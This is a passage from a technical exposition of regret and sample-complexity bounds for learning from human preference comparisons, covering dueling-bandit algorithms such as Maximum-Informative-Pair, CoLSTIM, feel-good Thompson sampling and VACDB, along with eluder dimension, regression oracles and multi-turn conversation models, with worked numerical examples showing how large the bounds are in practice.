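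Temperature-zero regret measures the loss to someone whose system uses the value model to pick an answer. It leaves out the loss to the people who supply the comparisons, because Kang's learner still shows them random responses. It is also an idealisation for language models, which can rank only a sample of the possible responses.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

After training, a developer may care only about the policy that goes into use. Its *suboptimality gap* is the average reward it loses on a new prompt:

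Gap(π̂) = E[R*(x, a*(x))] − E[R*(x, a)], with a drawn from π̂.

The KL-optimal policy in the example has a gap of 0.21. If the learner uses policy πₜ in round t, its expected plain regret is the sum of the gaps of π₁ through π_T. Chen and colleagues define regret as this sum.

A regret bound therefore also bounds the number of rounds needed for a good policy. In *online-to-batch conversion*, the developer saves all T policies and picks one at random for each new prompt. The gap of this mixture is the average of the T gaps, Regret(T)/T. If the regret is at most C√T, the gap is at most C/√T, which is no more than ε once T ≥ C²/ε². With C = 10, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes at most 10,000 rounds, and reaching 0.05 takes at most 40,000. If the regret were at most 10 log T instead, about 650 and 1,460 rounds would be enough.

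The guarantee covers the random mixture, not the last policy, because a learner may still be exploring when it stops. Suppose it always gave C in 100 of 10,000 rounds and always gave A in the others. The mixture has a gap of 0.01, but if the last round was one of the 100, the last policy has a gap of 1. Storing thousands of versions of a language model is impractical, and Chen and colleagues' experiments evaluate the policy from each of three training iterations separately. Their sample-size theorem doesn't directly cover those policies.

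The conversion also depends on the version of regret. For average regret, the developer has to pick a round at random and then pick at random between the two rules that chose its responses. Weak regret gives no such guarantee. A learner that shows A with C in every round has zero weak regret, but picking one of its two rules at random gives a gap of 0.5. KL-regularised regret bounds the shortfall in J, which can be zero while the reward gap is 0.21. For games between two policies, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) shows that the averaged policies come within Regret(T)/T of an equilibrium, or within twice that, depending on how the regret combines the two policies' losses.

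A round may also contain more than one comparison. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) gives a √T regret bound that improves by a factor of √k if the learner collects k comparisons per round. Average regret per round then shrinks like 1/√(kT), so the guarantee depends on the total number of comparisons, kT.

A bound on sample size can also give a bound on regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues consider a learner that finds the best option within n comparisons with probability 1 − 1/T and shows only that option afterwards. If the regret in each round is at most 1, the learner's expected regret is at most about n + 1. But a learner that needs few comparisons doesn't necessarily have low regret. Comparing A with B takes one label, and so does comparing B with C, but the second comparison has three times the average regret.

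### Comparing the bounds

Even for a single version of regret, the growth rate can be a poor guide to its size. Chen and Frazier's bound on weak regret is constant in T, but for answers A, B and C that constant is about 430. Each round without the best answer adds 1 to the regret, so the total can't exceed the number of rounds, and the bound is uninformative for the first 430. Their algorithm may do far better in practice, because the bound is a worst-case estimate.

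A bound with a slower rate can be the better guarantee if its other factors are smaller. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound that grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β = 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. For η = 2 the exponent is 0.6, which is worse than the usual 0.5, but the bound depends only polynomially on the other parameters. If its constant factor were 100 and a √T bound had an exponential factor of 22,000, the √T bound would become smaller only after about 10²³ rounds. Similarly, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) bounds average regret by a √T term without κ plus a lower-order term multiplied by κ, which can dominate for a long time when κ is large.

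If two guarantees bound different versions of regret, we can't tell which is stronger from their growth rates alone. Wu and colleagues prove that KL-regularised regret grows only like log T for a learner that draws one response from its current policy and the other from the reference policy. Their regret counts only the response from the current policy. Kang proves that temperature-zero regret stays bounded for a similar learner if the best response is always better than the others by some minimum margin.

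Suppose Wu and colleagues' learner has learned the exact rewards of A, B and C. With η = 2, its KL-regularised and temperature-zero regret are zero from then on. But its first response still loses 0.21 on average and its second loses 0.5, so its average regret is about 0.36 per round, or about 3,560 over the next 10,000 rounds. A log T bound on KL-regularised regret is therefore compatible with average regret that grows in proportion to T. A √T bound on average regret would be a much stronger guarantee for the people reading the answers.

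## How can a learner keep regret to the square root of the number of rounds?

Saha and Gopalan's algorithm *Maximum-Informative-Pair* has a √T bound on average regret in the *linear contextual dueling bandit* setting. Each prompt comes with a set of candidate responses, and the learner picks two. A person then chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a latent reward that is linear in known features. To keep the formulas simple, we assume that every feature vector φ(x, a) has length at most 1.

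### Maximum-Informative-Pair

Let w = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) be the learner's uncertainty about a pair with feature difference z. With high probability, the confidence ellipsoid limits the error in the pair's estimated reward difference to βw. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For an initial period, show random pairs, so that the comparisons test every feature.
2. Fit the weights θ̂ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
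3. When a prompt arrives, keep every response that could still be the best one. A response stays if its estimated reward falls short of each rival's by no more than βw for that pair.
4. Among the responses that remain, show the pair with the largest w.
5. Record the person's choice, add zzᵀ to V, and return to step 2.

Suppose three answers A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the error bounds βw are 0.3 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. C is 0.9 behind A, which is more than their bound of 0.5, so the learner drops C. B is only 0.2 behind A, which is within their bound of 0.3, so B stays. The learner then shows A with B. Comparing B with C would be more informative, but C has already been ruled out as a poor answer. Once B also falls behind A by more than their error bound, the learner shows A twice and has no regret on that prompt.

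### Why the regret grows like √T

Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round. Then step 3 never eliminates the best response a*, because its true reward is at least as high as any other response's and the estimate is off by at most βw.

Now take either of the two responses that the learner shows, and call it a. Since a survived step 3, its estimated reward is at most βw(a, a*) below that of a*. Allowing for the error in the estimate, its true reward is at most 2βw(a, a*) below. Both a and a* were available in step 4, and the learner picked the most uncertain pair, so w(a, a*) can't exceed wₜ, the uncertainty of the pair it showed. This holds for both responses, so

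average regret in round t ≤ 2βwₜ.

A round can therefore add a lot of regret only when the learner is very uncertain about the pair it shows, and showing that pair reduces the uncertainty. The rest of the proof bounds the sum of these uncertainties over T rounds.

With a single feature and z = 1 every time, w is about 1/√n after n comparisons, and its sum over T rounds is about 2√T. If the learner tests d features in turn, each feature gets T/d comparisons and contributes about 2√(T/d), for a total of about 2√(dT). Over 10,000 rounds, the sum is about 200 for one feature and 400 for four.

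Real comparisons test mixtures of features, so the general argument uses the determinant of V. Adding zzᵀ to V multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + w². Since each z has length at most 2, the determinant can't exceed (λ + 4T/d)^d after T rounds. Taking logarithms gives

Σ log(1 + wₜ²) ≤ d log(1 + 4T/(λd)).

If λ is at least 4, then every wₜ is at most 1, and wₜ² ≤ 2 log(1 + wₜ²). The squares wₜ² therefore add up to at most 2d log(1 + 4T/(λd)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ wₜ is at most √(T Σ wₜ²), so

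Σ wₜ ≤ √(2dT log(1 + 4T/(λd))).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the √(dT) of the simple example. Since β is of order κ√d, multiplying by 2β gives regret of order κ√d × √(dT) = κd√T.

The determinant argument works for any sequence of prompts, even one that an adversary chooses. But Di and colleagues point out that random pairs in the initial period may never test some features if the environment chooses the candidates arbitrarily. They replace this period with a small penalty on large weights in the fit, which keeps the estimate stable from the first round.

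### Removing a factor of √d

The d in the bound κd√T is the product of two factors of √d. One comes from the number of directions the learner has to test. The other comes from β, because the ellipsoid bounds the error in all directions at once. If the learner had chosen all its comparisons in advance, the error for any particular pair would be of order κw, without the √d. Making the bound hold for every pair among K responses would add only a factor of about √log K.

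A learner that uses people's earlier answers to choose its next comparisons can't use this sharper estimate directly, because the errors in the answers are not independent of which comparisons it made. If a response does badly in its first few comparisons by chance, the learner stops showing it and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the low estimate.

Saha and Gopalan's staged algorithm, which later papers call Sta'D, restores this independence by separating the data into stages. In the version Bengs and colleagues describe, stage s has a target precision of 2^(−s), which is ½ for stage 1. For each prompt, the learner starts at stage 1 with all K responses and uses only the answers filed under that stage. If its estimate of the reward difference for some pair is less precise than the target, it shows that pair and files the answer under stage 1. If every pair meets the target,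 it drops the responses whose estimated reward is more than ½ below the highest and moves on to stage 2 with the rest. Once it knows the reward differences of all remaining pairs to within 1/√T, it shows a pair that looks good and doesn't use the answer for learning.

Whether an answer enters a stage depends on the features of the pair and on answers from earlier stages, but never on other answers in the same stage, so the sharper estimate is valid within a stage. A stage with n comparisons reaches a precision of about κ√(d log K / n), and the regret in each of its rounds is a small multiple of that. The regret over its n rounds is therefore about κ√(dn log K), and the regret over all the stages is of order κ√(dT log K).

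For 4,096 features and 16 responses per prompt, this replaces the factor d = 4,096 with √(d log K), or about 107. But the better bound requires the learner to ignore most of its data whenever it makes an estimate. Bengs and colleagues did not simulate staged algorithms because such algorithms usually perform poorly in simulations.

### Is the lower bound d√T or √(dT)?

A lower bound shows how much regret every algorithm must have on some problem. Saha and Gopalan prove one of order √(dT). Later papers quote both √(dT) and d√T, which are each correct for different sets of responses.

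Regret can be on the order of √(dT) even when each prompt has only two responses. Suppose there are d = 100 types of prompt and T = 1,000,000 rounds, with 10,000 comparisons for each type. The two responses to a type-j prompt differ only in feature j, and the better one's value is higher by √(d/T) = 0.01. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.02, twice the gap itself, so the learner often can't tell which response is better. It loses about 0.01 in a fixed share of the rounds, so its total regret is on the order of √(dT) = 10,000.

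Bengs and colleagues get regret of d√T by constructing a problem in which all d features matter for every prompt. Each feature is +1 or −1, and there is a response for each of the 2^d combinations. Each weight is +1/√T or −1/√T, which is too small for T comparisons to determine its sign reliably. With 100 features and a million rounds, each wrong sign loses 0.002 per round. A learner that gets half the signs wrong therefore loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in total, which equals d√T and is ten times the loss in the example with two responses.

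These feature vectors have length √d. For vectors of length at most 1, Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of only √(dT). *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) shows that this bound is too weak by a factor of √d when the learner can choose any vector in the unit ball. This is because we can divide the features by √d and multiply the weights by √d without changing any reward, and the weights still have length at most 1 as long as T is at least d².

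| Source | Lower bound | Version of regret | Feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gopalan | √(dT) | average | as in ordinary linear bandits |
| Bengs and colleagues | d√T | weak | each feature between −1 and 1 |
| Bengs and colleagues | √(dT) | weak | length at most 1 |
| Li, Zhao and Gu | d√T | average | every vector of length at most 1 |

Li, Zhao and Gu also attribute a d√T lower bound to the later conference version of Saha and Gopalan's work, but that version proves a lower bound of √(dT). Di and colleagues cite the d√T bound from Bengs and colleagues and correctly add that it requires exponentially many responses.

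The upper bounds fit this pattern. If K is about 2^d, then log K is about 0.7d, so the staged algorithm's √(dT log K) is also of order d√T. Up to κ and logarithmic factors, Maximum-Informative-Pair is therefore optimal when there are that many responses, and the staged algorithm is when there are few.

### CoLSTIM: adding random noise

Maximum-Informative-Pair has two practical weaknesses. It has to examine every pair of remaining responses, and it chooses a pair by uncertainty alone, even when one response looks much better than the others. Three later methods choose the pair differently.

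CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, chooses one response at a time. It first adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, with more noise for less certain estimates, and picks the response with the highest total. The noise comes from the distribution that the choice model assumes for people's perceptions, which is Gumbel in the Bradley–Terry model. CoLSTIM then picks a challenger, the response with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty relative to its opponent. This bonus is a form of *optimism* because the learner treats an uncertain challenger as if it were as good as the data allow.

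In simulations with 50 responses and 10 features, CoLSTIM had less regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair, which did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds in total to select the pairs, while Maximum-Informative-Pair took about 160. CoLSTIM still had less regret when people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and it wrongly used Gaussian noise. The size of the difference is uncertain because Bengs and colleagues had to guess the settings for Maximum-Informative-Pair. When Di and colleagues tuned both algorithms on a problem with five features, CoLSTIM did only slightly better.

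The random noise matters less to the theory than to the algorithm's design, since Bengs and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds when the noise is arbitrarily small. In that case, the learner shows the response with the highest estimate and relies on the optimistic choice of challenger to explore.

The abstract of the CoLSTIM paper gives a regret of order √(dT) for d features and T rounds, but the main theorem gives d√T. The better rate needs an extra condition, that the sum of 1/√(smallest eigenvalue of V) over the rounds is at most c√T for a constant c. This means the comparisons must keep testing even the least-tested direction at a steady rate. But c must grow with d. After t comparisons, the d eigenvalues add up to at most about 4t, so the smallest is at most about 4t/d. The sum in the condition is therefore at least about √(dT), which makes c at least about √d. Multiplying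 the sum by a confidence width of order √d gives d√T again, so the extra condition doesn't remove a factor of √d from the regret when d is large.

### Feel-good Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* explores by randomly drawing a set of weights that is plausible given the data and acting as if those weights were true. Li, Zhao and Gu adapt it to comparisons by independently drawing two sets of weights in each round and showing the response that each set scores highest. While data are scarce, these are often two different responses, which the learner can then compare. As data accumulate, the two are more often the same, and both tend to be the best response.

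In the worst case, ordinary Thompson sampling explores too little to match the best regret bounds. The "feel-good" version, which Tong Zhang introduced for numerical rewards, corrects this by making optimistic weights more likely. Li, Zhao and Gu draw θ with probability proportional to

p₀(θ) exp( ¼ℓ(θ) + μ Σ maxₐ [R_θ(xᵢ, a) − R_θ(xᵢ, bᵢ)] ).

Here p₀ is the prior distribution, ℓ is the log-likelihood, and R_θ is the reward according to θ. For the draw that selects one of the two responses, bᵢ is the other response shown in round i. The sum is large if much better responses than bᵢ were available according to θ. The factor μ is proportional to 1/√T, so this optimism is weaker in longer experiments.

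Measuring the reward relative to bᵢ is new in the version for comparisons, and the proof depends on it. A comparison provides evidence only about the difference between two responses, so the proof splits the regret into errors in these differences. Because the two draws are independent given the past data, each set of weights is independent of the opposing response.

The resulting bound is of order e^B d√T, where all rewards lie between −B and B. Reward differences can then be as large as 2B, so κ = (e^B + e^(−B))², and e^B is roughly √κ. The bound is therefore d√(κT) in the notation for the other algorithms, which is smaller than Maximum-Informative-Pair's bound by a factor of √κ.

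In simulations with 32 responses, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, feel-good Thompson sampling had much less regret than CoLSTIM and Maximum-Informative-Pair, even though Li, Zhao and Gu tuned those algorithms. It also did well with μ = 0, which makes it ordinary Thompson sampling, so the feel-good term may matter only for difficult problems that random simulations rarely produce.

### Variance-aware bounds

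A comparison that people decide 50–50 is noisier than one they decide 99–1. If p is the probability of one choice, the variance of the outcome is v = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. Di and colleagues build this into a staged algorithm called VACDB. It estimates the variance from the data and uses narrower confidence widths when outcomes are predictable. Within each stage it weights the comparisons, and in the final stage it shows the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus. Its regret is of order

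κd√(Σ vₜ) + κ²d.

Since vₜ is at most ¼, this is never worse than order κd√T for large T. At the opposite extreme, the better response always wins and all variances are zero. Di and colleagues stress that regret is then only of order d, but their theorem doesn't cover this case. It assumes a link function with a positive slope everywhere, whereas the link function for people who never make mistakes would jump from 0 to 1.

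The possible gain is limited under the Bradley–Terry model because the slope of σ equals the variance of the outcome, so vₜ is at least 1/κ. Even if every comparison were as lopsided as possible, the first term would still be κd√(T/κ) = d√(κT). A successful learner also tends to compare good responses with each other, and people's choices between those are close to 50–50. Predictable outcomes are most common early on, while the learner is still showing bad responses.

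Di and colleagues simulated VACDB with five features, multiplying the true weights by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and its regret fell as the weights grew. Larger weights make choices more predictable, but they also widen the gaps between responses, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of low variance from that of easier decisions.

### Updating without refitting

Most of these algorithms refit the value model after every round, so their total computation over T rounds grows like T² log T. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues replaced the refit with one small gradient step per comparison and saw little change in regret, but their theorem doesn't cover this shortcut.

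Li and colleagues prove a √T bound for their method of making a single update per comparison. The learner's running summary of past comparisons is a matrix H, which adds up zzᵀ over them, each multiplied by the slope σ′ at the estimated reward difference. After a comparison with feature difference z and outcome y, the learner moves the weights to

θ + s(H + sσ′(z·θ)zzᵀ)⁻¹ (y − σ(z·θ))z,

where s is a step size. If the new weights are longer than the assumed maximum, it moves them back to the nearest allowed point. Then it adds the new comparison to H, using the slope at the updated weights.

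Suppose there is one feature, with s = 1, H = 1 and θ = 0, and a person prefers the response with the higher feature value, so z = 1 and y = 1. The predicted probability was 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so θ moves up by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. If the next comparison has the same outcome, the prediction is off by 0.40 and H has grown to 1.24, so θ moves up by 0.27. The weights move further after surprising outcomes and less in directions that many comparisons have tested. The update stays accurate without the old data because H records how precisely the earlier comparisons determine the weights in each direction.

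The computation then grows in proportion to T, while the storage stays constant. The storage can still be large, since H has d² entries, or about 17 million for 4,096 features. Storing the feature differences of 4,096 comparisons would take the same amount of memory, so the method saves memory only after 4,096 rounds.

Li and colleagues choose pairs by the Maximum-Informative-Pair rule, with H in place of V. Because H weights comparisons by their slopes, the confidence width is of order √d, with no factor of κ. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so a pair's uncertainty under H is at most √κ times its uncertainty under V. The same proof then gives regret of order √d × √κ × √(dT) = d√(κT), compared with κd√T for refitting.

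Li and colleagues argue that the remaining √κ is unavoidable when regret measures lost reward instead of lost winning probability. A later bound by Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes is evidence against this, because it removes κ from the √T term for average regret. The later result is plausible because good responses are close in value, so comparisons between them are informative however large κ is elsewhere.

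Li and colleagues first released their paper in February 2025 as *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*. By October 2025 they had renamed it *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, and the NeurIPS conference lists it under that title.

### How large is the bound?

Li and colleagues use language-model features with d = 4,096. If κ is only 5, no two responses to a prompt differ by more than about 1 in reward. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for Maximum-Informative-Pair on average loss per round is then κd/√T = 20,480/√T, which falls below 0.1 only after about 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons. The InstructGPT team had at most about 1.2 million comparisons, which gives a bound of about 19. The loss per round cannot exceed about 1, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has about 420 million comparisons.

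The table shows how many comparisons each bound needs to fall below 0.1, for κ = 5 and for κ = 172, the average that Li and colleagues measured:

| Bound on total regret | κ = 5 | κ = 172 |
|---|---|---|
| κd√T, refitting | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| d√(κT), one-pass updating | 8 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| κ√(dT log K), staged, K = 16 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The missing constants make the real requirements larger. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, for example, H starts at about 890,000 times the identity matrix when d = 4,096 and κ = 5, while a single comparison adds at most 1 in any direction. CoLSTIM's guarantee requires the learner to make of order κ²d² log T random comparisons before it begins to choose them, which is already about 10¹⁰ comparisons for T = 4 × 10¹⁰.

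The lower bound doesn't show that such numbers are necessary. The proof by Bengs and colleagues gives d√T multiplied by a constant, e^(−12)/8, that is less than one millionth. The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with d and T, but for κ = 5 they differ by a factor of more than six million, so a designer can't use either one to decide how many labels to buy.

Under the κd√T bound, halving the number of features cuts the required comparisons to a quarter. Limiting the choice to 16 candidates per prompt helps even more, because the staged bound requires about 1,500 times fewer comparisons than κd√T. However, regret is then measured against the best of the 16, so it leaves out any loss from all 16 being mediocre.

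The problem may also be easier than the number of features suggests. The proof limits the growth of the determinant of V by assuming that the comparisons spread over all d directions. If almost all the differences between responses lay in 50 directions, the determinant would grow much more slowly, and κd/√T, with d = 50 instead of 4,096, would fall below 0.1 after about 6 million comparisons. A designer can check this before paying for any labels by computing the eigenvalues of V from the responses.

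The ranking of pairs by w doesn't depend on the loose constants β and κ either, because neither appears in w. They matter in step 3, when the learner decides which responses to drop. If β is as large as the theory requires, the learner drops almost nothing and keeps showing people bad answers to gather information. In simulations, researchers therefore tune β or replace it with a simpler, smaller value, and the theorem's regret bound no longer applies to the algorithm they run.

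## Do the guarantees hold for complex value models and long conversations?

The √T bounds for linear dueling bandits assume that the value model is a weighted sum of fixed features and that prompts arrive independently of the assistant's earlier replies. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, and each reply in a conversation affects what the user writes next. Researchers have proved bounds without these simplifications, but only by making other strong assumptions or accepting much slower rates.

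### The eluder dimension

In the linear proof, the number of features, d, limits how often the learner can be very uncertain about a pair. The *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, does the same for any class of functions.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the learner knows only that one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. It tries them one by one and keeps finding zeros. Before each of the first 999 tries, two reward functions that fit all the data so far can still give the next response different values, because the response worth 1 could be that one or a later one. The eluder dimension is therefore 999. If the reward were instead an unknown weight times one known feature, a single exact observation would reveal the weight, and the eluder dimension would be 1.

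With noisy data, the definition needs a tolerance ε. An item z is ε-independent of earlier items z₁, …, zₙ if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

√(Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))²) ≤ ε but |f(z) − f′(z)| > ε.

The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest sequence in which every item is independent of the ones before it, at some tolerance of at least ε. For a linear model with d features, it is of order d log(1/ε). When the feedback is a comparison, an item is a pair of responses and f gives the difference between their rewards.

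To see how d_E replaces d, suppose the learner keeps every reward function within β of its best fit, measured by the same root of summed squares over past pairs. A pair is surprising if two of these functions disagree about it by more than ε. Each surprising pair, as it arrives, goes into a bin whose contents it is independent of, so no bin can hold more than d_E pairs. If a pair fits into none of k bins, the two functions that disagree about it must also disagree about the contents of every bin, which adds more than ε² per bin to their total squared disagreement. That total can't exceed (2β)² because both functions are within β of the best fit. So k is less than 4β²/ε², and there are at most about 4β²d_E/ε² surprising pairs.

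The n-th largest disagreement is therefore at most about 2β√(d_E/n), and the disagreements over T rounds sum to at most about 4β√(d_E T). The corresponding bound in the linear proof is β√(dT), up to a logarithmic factor. The width β also depends on the class. Ignoring κ, it is of order √log N for a class of N functions and √d for a linear model, so the linear bound becomes the familiar d√T.

For neural networks, the eluder dimension d_E can be extremely large. Consider a single artificial neuron that computes max(0, 2v·x − 1), where x is a list of d features, v is a list of d weights, and both have length 1. Its output is 1 when x = v and 0 whenever v·x is at most ½. If every feature is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that two such lists have a product above ½ to e^(−d/8). There must therefore be a set of about e^(d/16) lists in which no two have a product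 above ½. On this set, the neuron can give any one response a value of 1 and all the others 0. For d = 4,096, the set has about 10¹¹¹ members, and d_E is at least about that large. The same is true for a network that contains such a neuron.

If only one response among 10¹¹¹ is good, no learner could find it by trial and error. But responses that closely resemble a good one are usually good too. The eluder dimension, d_E, is large because the class includes reward functions with isolated peaks, even if people's actual preferences have none. A huge d_E makes the bound uninformative, but it doesn't imply that a neural value model will learn slowly. Some bounds under KL regularisation avoid the eluder dimension altogether.

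### Very wide networks

Verma and colleagues prove a bound for neural networks by assuming the network is extremely wide. Training barely moves the individual weights of such a network from their random starting values, so its output is almost linear in those changes. The features of a response are then the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. These features stay fixed, so the proof for linear models carries over.

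The bound replaces d with an *effective dimension* d̃, the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix like V built from all the pairs available over the T rounds. Verma and colleagues prove that the average regret is at most of order κd̃√T, plus a term that depends on the complexity of the reward function. This bound is sublinear only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

The required width is far beyond any real network. With m neurons per layer and T comparisons, the error from treating the network as linear scales as T^(4/3) m^(−1/6). The proof requires this error to be about 1/T. If all other factors are 1, m must be about T¹⁴, which is 10⁴² neurons per layer for a thousand comparisons.

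Two of the assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. The theorem requires the derivative features of all the prompt–response combinations to be linearly independent by some margin λ₀. If λ₀ stays fixed as T grows, every round adds new directions, d̃ grows in proportion to T, and the bound on total regret grows like T^1.5, which is useless. The bound can be sublinear only if λ₀ shrinks quickly as T grows, and a smaller λ₀ requires an even wider network. Learning better features from feedback is a main reason to train the whole network, but the theorem doesn't cover this because the features never change in its setting.

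### Regression oracles

A different approach treats the value model as a black box, called a *regression oracle*, that predicts people's choices. The proof depends on how accurate the predictions are, but not on how the model makes them.

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, use this approach without assuming a latent reward. For each prompt with K possible responses, their oracle predicts a table with the entries

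f(x)[a, b] = 2P(a preferred to b | x) − 1,

which are 0 for an even contest and 1 if everyone prefers a. Realisability here means that the true table is among those the oracle can represent. This is a general preference model, so preferences may run in a circle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, no response is best.

*Best-response regret* deals with this by measuring how well the strongest opponent would do against the learner's responses. The opponent knows the true preferences and the learner's probabilities, and it can change its response every round. A learner that always showed A would have a regret of 0.46 per round, because C beats A, while one that showed A, B and C with equal probability each round would have none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strongest opponent always shows the best response, and best-response regret is twice preference regret.

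Saha and Krishnamurthy assume an *online* oracle, which predicts each choice before it is revealed. For any sequence of pairs, the oracle's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most Reg(T). Under realisability, the squared differences between its predictions and the true table entries then also sum to at most Reg(T).

A simplified argument shows how good predictions lead to low regret. Suppose the learner draws both responses independently with probabilities p. For an opponent that plays response i, let e be the oracle's error on the contest between i and one of the learner's responses. For any γ > 0,

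e ≤ γp(i)e² + 1/(4γp(i)).

The learner's expected loss to i is thus at most i's predicted advantage, plus 1/(4γp(i)), plus γ times the expected squared error on the pair the learner shows. Some choice of p always makes the first two terms add up to K/(4γ) for every i. Over T rounds, regret is therefore at most KT/(4γ) + γReg(T), and choosing γ to minimize this bound gives √(KT·Reg(T)).

In this scheme the learner explores because if it almost never shows response i, 1/(4γp(i)) becomes large. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and the oracle predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. With γ = 10, the learner draws B about 5% of the time, and with γ = 100 only about 0.5%. Longer runs use a larger γ, so the learner relies more on the oracle.

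For a class of N functions, Reg(T) is of order log N and regret is of order √(KT log N). This bound depends on K instead of the eluder dimension. In the example with one good response among 1,000, K is 1,000 and the eluder dimension is 999, so the search is still difficult. The bound is useful if another model first proposes 16 candidates per prompt, but not if the learner may choose any of 10⁴⁷⁰ texts.

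### Offline oracles

An online oracle has to perform well on every possible sequence of data, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) defines an *offline* oracle as one that returns the function that best fits the data collected so far. Ordinary training is meant to find this function, for example by maximum likelihood.

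A good fit to past data guarantees good predictions only on similar data, so proofs with offline oracles usually assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution. The learner also changes the data whenever it changes how it picks responses, so it has to keep its rule fixed for a while before retraining. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) showed that with numerical rewards a learner can do this and still have optimal regret, with only about log T calls to the oracle over T rounds. For example, a learner that retrains each time its data double would retrain about 20 times in a million rounds. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) gives a general framework for reducing bandit problems with numerical rewards to offline regression.

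In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) extend offline oracles to comparisons. They keep the general preference model and best-response regret, and choose the response probabilities by solving a regularised min–max problem. Their regret bound for K responses is of order K√T. Ignoring the oracle's error, this is four times the online bound when K = 16, but developers can approximate the offline oracle by normal training.

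The main result is for continuous actions, where a response is a point in a d-dimensional space and K is infinite. Regret is then of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

The √(dT) rate seems to fall below the d√T lower bound that Li, Zhao and Gu proved for linear rewards when the learner can choose any vector in the unit ball. This is probably because √(dT) leaves out the oracle's error in fitting the value model. With d unknown weights, the total squared error is typically of order d, and including it gives √(d × d × T) = d√T. A designer can therefore compare this rate with those of the linear algorithms only after including that error.

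*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav et al., 2026) replaces assumptions about the function class with the assumption that the loss is convex. The learner tunes a continuous setting, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. In each round, people compare two settings on opposite sides of the current one, and the learner moves towards the winner. On average, these steps approximately follow the downward slope of the loss. Regret after T rounds is of order T^(3/4), even if the loss function changes arbitrarily from round to round. At that rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many when regret is of order √T. Convexity may be a reasonable assumption for a few numerical settings, but there is no obvious sense in which the value of a text is convex in its words.

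### Comparing whole conversations

A complete answer can count as one action because nothing outside the assistant intervenes while it writes. In a conversation, the user's replies intervene. If the user would ask the same follow-up questions whatever the assistant wrote, each reply could still be a separate bandit round. Otherwise the learner needs a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Its state is the conversation so far, its action is the assistant's next reply, and its transition probabilities describe how the user responds. One complete conversation of H turns is a *trajectory*, τ, and a person compares two of them:

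P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(Σ r(sₕ, aₕ) − Σ r(s′ₕ, a′ₕ)),

where r is the latent reward for one turn and each sum runs over the H turns of its trajectory.

Suppose that, for the user with the broken program, a guess at the fault is worth 0.6 but leads to a second answer worth 0.2, while asking for the error message is worth 0.3 and leads to an answer worth 1. The totals are 0.8 and 1.3, so people prefer the conversation with the question 62% of the time. A bandit learner that collected comparisons of first replies alone would favour the guess.

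If r is linear, the learner can add up the features over each conversation and fit the same likelihood as before. Choosing the comparisons is harder, because Maximum-Informative-Pair can pick any two responses, whereas a learner in an MDP can choose only the two policies, and the resulting conversations also depend on the user's replies. Finding the most informative pair of policies is computationally intractable even when there are few enough states to list in a small table.

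Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid this search by adding noise. Their learner fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise that is larger in less tested directions. It then plans backwards from the last turn, also adding noise to the estimated value of later turns. It compares a conversation from the resulting policy with one from the previous round's policy, because two conversations from the same policy would become more alike as the policy settled, and comparing them would reveal little. To save labels, the learner can also skip comparisons whose outcome it can already predict.

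The running time is polynomial. Their regret adds the losses of both policies, which makes it twice the average regret, and the bound is of order

d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

where γ² is κ plus the square of the longest allowed weight vector. This assumes a label in essentially every informative round. With 10 features, five turns and rewards between 0 and 1 per turn, κ is about 150 and γ about 13. Even without constants and logarithms, the second term is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. Regret can't exceed 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 5 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

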